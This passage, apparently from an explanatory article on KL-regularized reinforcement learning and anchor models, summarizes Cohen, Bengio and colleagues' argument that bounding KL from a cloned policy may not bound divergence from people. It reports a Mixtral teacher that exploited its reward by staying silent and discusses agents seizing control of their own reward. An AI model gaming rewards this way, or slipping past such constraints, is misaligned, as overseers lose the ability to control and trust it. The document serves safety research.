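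*EMA Policy Gradient* replaced such occasional resets with a moving average. Starting from the same model as ProRL, its method scored 53.9% on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, compared with 50.8% for GRPO. A 3-billion-parameter model that answered questions using a search engine improved from 29.7% to 45.8% on HotpotQA. Both runs also used a more accurate estimate of the KL divergence, so the moving-average anchor accounts for only part of the gains.

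In these reasoning tasks a program checks the answer, so drift is less dangerous than with a learned reward. Drift is also a problem when the anchor contains information that the reward lacks. *EMAgnet* (2026) uses an averaged policy to regularize self-play in large games. In Diplomacy, such an anchor would keep an agent close to its own recent play rather than to human conventions.

Gradually reducing the weight on a fixed anchor also lets the policy move away from it. *ANCHOR* (2026) does this for policies that train offline and then continue training online. An initial β of 2.0 kept the policy closer to the offline one than a β of 0.5 did, but the difference shrank as both weights decreased. Unlike a moving anchor, a fading weight eventually removes the penalty on large updates.

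### Keeping an old anchor beside a new one

Developers can have a recent anchor without unlimited drift if they also keep the original one. The StarCraft agent TStarBot-X combined the two, and so does DAR, the language model method in the AWAC section. DAR gives the SFT model a share α of the penalty and the current model the rest. If training repeats this update with a fixed reward until nothing changes, the closed form leads to

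π\* ∝ μ · exp( r / (αβ) )

where μ is the SFT model. The policy therefore stops where a single fixed anchor with weight αβ would have stopped it. In the running example with β = 0.5, the share of right answers levels off at 5% for α = 0.5 and at 75% for α = 0.25. At α = 0, nothing limits the drift. This fits DAR's experiments, in which the policy began to exploit the reward once the SFT model's share was zero.

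The original anchor still has to be good enough to justify its share. If it almost never gives a correct answer, α has to be small, which loosens the limit the anchor sets.

### Why staying close to a clone may not mean staying close to people

Even a fixed anchor is usually a model trained to imitate the people whose behavior developers trust. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that bounding the policy's KL divergence from this model may not bound its divergence from those people.

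Their argument begins with the fact that cloning makes the forward KL divergence from people to the clone small, but doesn't ensure that the reverse KL is small. Suppose people never take a certain harmful action, but the clone takes it once in a thousand times and otherwise matches them. The forward KL is only about 0.001. A policy that behaves exactly like the clone has zero divergence from the clone, but the reverse KL from that policy to the people is infinite, because the policy sometimes does what they never do.

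The main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that considers every computable explanation of the data and gives more weight to shorter ones. One explanation might be a program that behaves as people do. Another is the same program with the added clause "after event E, maximize reward". Until E first happens, both programs make identical predictions, so no amount of data can favor one over the other, and only the length of the clause counts against the second. If the clause takes 20 bits, programs of this kind keep at least 1/2²⁰ (about a millionth) of the imitator's belief.

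After E happens, a reinforcement learning agent can adopt the reward-maximizing behavior with a total KL divergence of at most about 14 nats, no matter how long it continues. More demonstrations help only by leaving fewer simple events that have never happened before, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this raises the required KL divergence extremely slowly.

One experiment tested part of the argument on Mixtral, an open language model, with one copy playing a teacher and another playing a student. The teacher earned up to 1 point for each student reply, depending on how positive the reply was. Its total KL from the original model was limited to 10 or 20 nats per conversation. With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and each empty reply counted as neutral and earned 0.5 points. The first few silences used most of the allowed KL. After that,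 the original model also predicted silence, so staying silent added almost no KL. GPT-3.5 preferred the original model's teacher in 89% of comparisons with the 20-nat version and 85% with the 10-nat version.

The teacher with the 10-nat budget fell silent less consistently. Under either budget, silence was no less frequent in longer conversations, even though the allowed divergence per token was smaller. A policy can therefore change its behavior completely while its average KL per token stays low.

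The theorem's assumptions are much stronger than anything the experiment tested. No computer can run the ideal imitator, and real clones may give unlikely explanations less weight than it does. The robot clones that Rudner and colleagues studied became too certain in new situations, where the ideal imitator stays uncertain. Cohen and colleagues reply that if even perfectly careful prediction leads to this problem, developers should be wary as real models get closer to such prediction.

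The theorem's bound also includes the length of the program that computes the reward. That program is short if the agent adds up rewards it observes, as in the paper's main example of an agent that seizes control of its own reward. A reward model with billions of parameters would make the bound too large to be informative, unless the model has a simple flaw to exploit. Rewarding silence was such a flaw, but the researchers acknowledge that the experiment did not test whether reward-maximizing policies are generally simple.

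They also did not measure how far the silent teacher was from real people. A divergence of 10 nats corresponds to behavior with a probability of about one in 22,000, and they considered it implausible that even one in 22,000 real teachers would keep answering with silence. That seems reasonable for classrooms, but Mixtral learned from text, which may contain transcripts with missing turns. An experiment with a known program as the demonstrator could measure both divergences and settle the question.

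RLHF usually penalizes divergence with a coefficient instead of setting a fixed limit. At InstructGPT's β of 0.02, the penalty for 14 nats is 0.28 points of reward, so a one-time switch to any exploit that gains more than that would increase the penalized reward. Resetting the anchor after the switch would remove even this penalty, because the new anchor would already include the exploit.

A different distance measure may help, but not every alternative does. Cohen and colleagues show that under a limit on total variation, which adds up differences in probability, only the actions that maximize the reward become more likely. This happens even when the anchor perfectly imitates the trusted people. The chi-squared penalty would be much harsher than KL on the 20-bit clause, where the probability ratio is about a million, but it would be equally harsh on a useful new behavior with the same low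 probability under the clone.

Their remedy is a *pessimistic imitator*, which keeps a set of plausible explanations of the demonstrations and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If three equally weighted explanations give an action probabilities of 0.1, 0.05 and 0.0001, their average is about 0.05. A policy that always takes that action has a KL of 3.0 nats from the average and 9.2 nats from the pessimistic imitator. The lowest probabilities may add up to less than 1, and the agent uses the remaining probability to ask a person for help. If the set includes the true description of the demonstrators, the policy's KL from the pessimistic imitator is at least as large as its KL from the demonstrators, so limiting the first also limits the second.

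Nobody knows how to compute this imitator efficiently. A group of differently trained models could approximate it, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend this where mistakes could be catastrophic, because the same possibility might be missing from all the models. The agent also needs people available to help, although the theory implies that it will need their help less and less often.

In unfamiliar situations, the Gaussian process lets the policy explore, while the pessimistic imitator makes it stop and ask for help. Exploration suited the simulated hand because it earned reward only when the door was open, so a bad action earned nothing. If the reward may be wrong in unfamiliar situations, exploration can lead the policy to the errors, and asking for help is safer.
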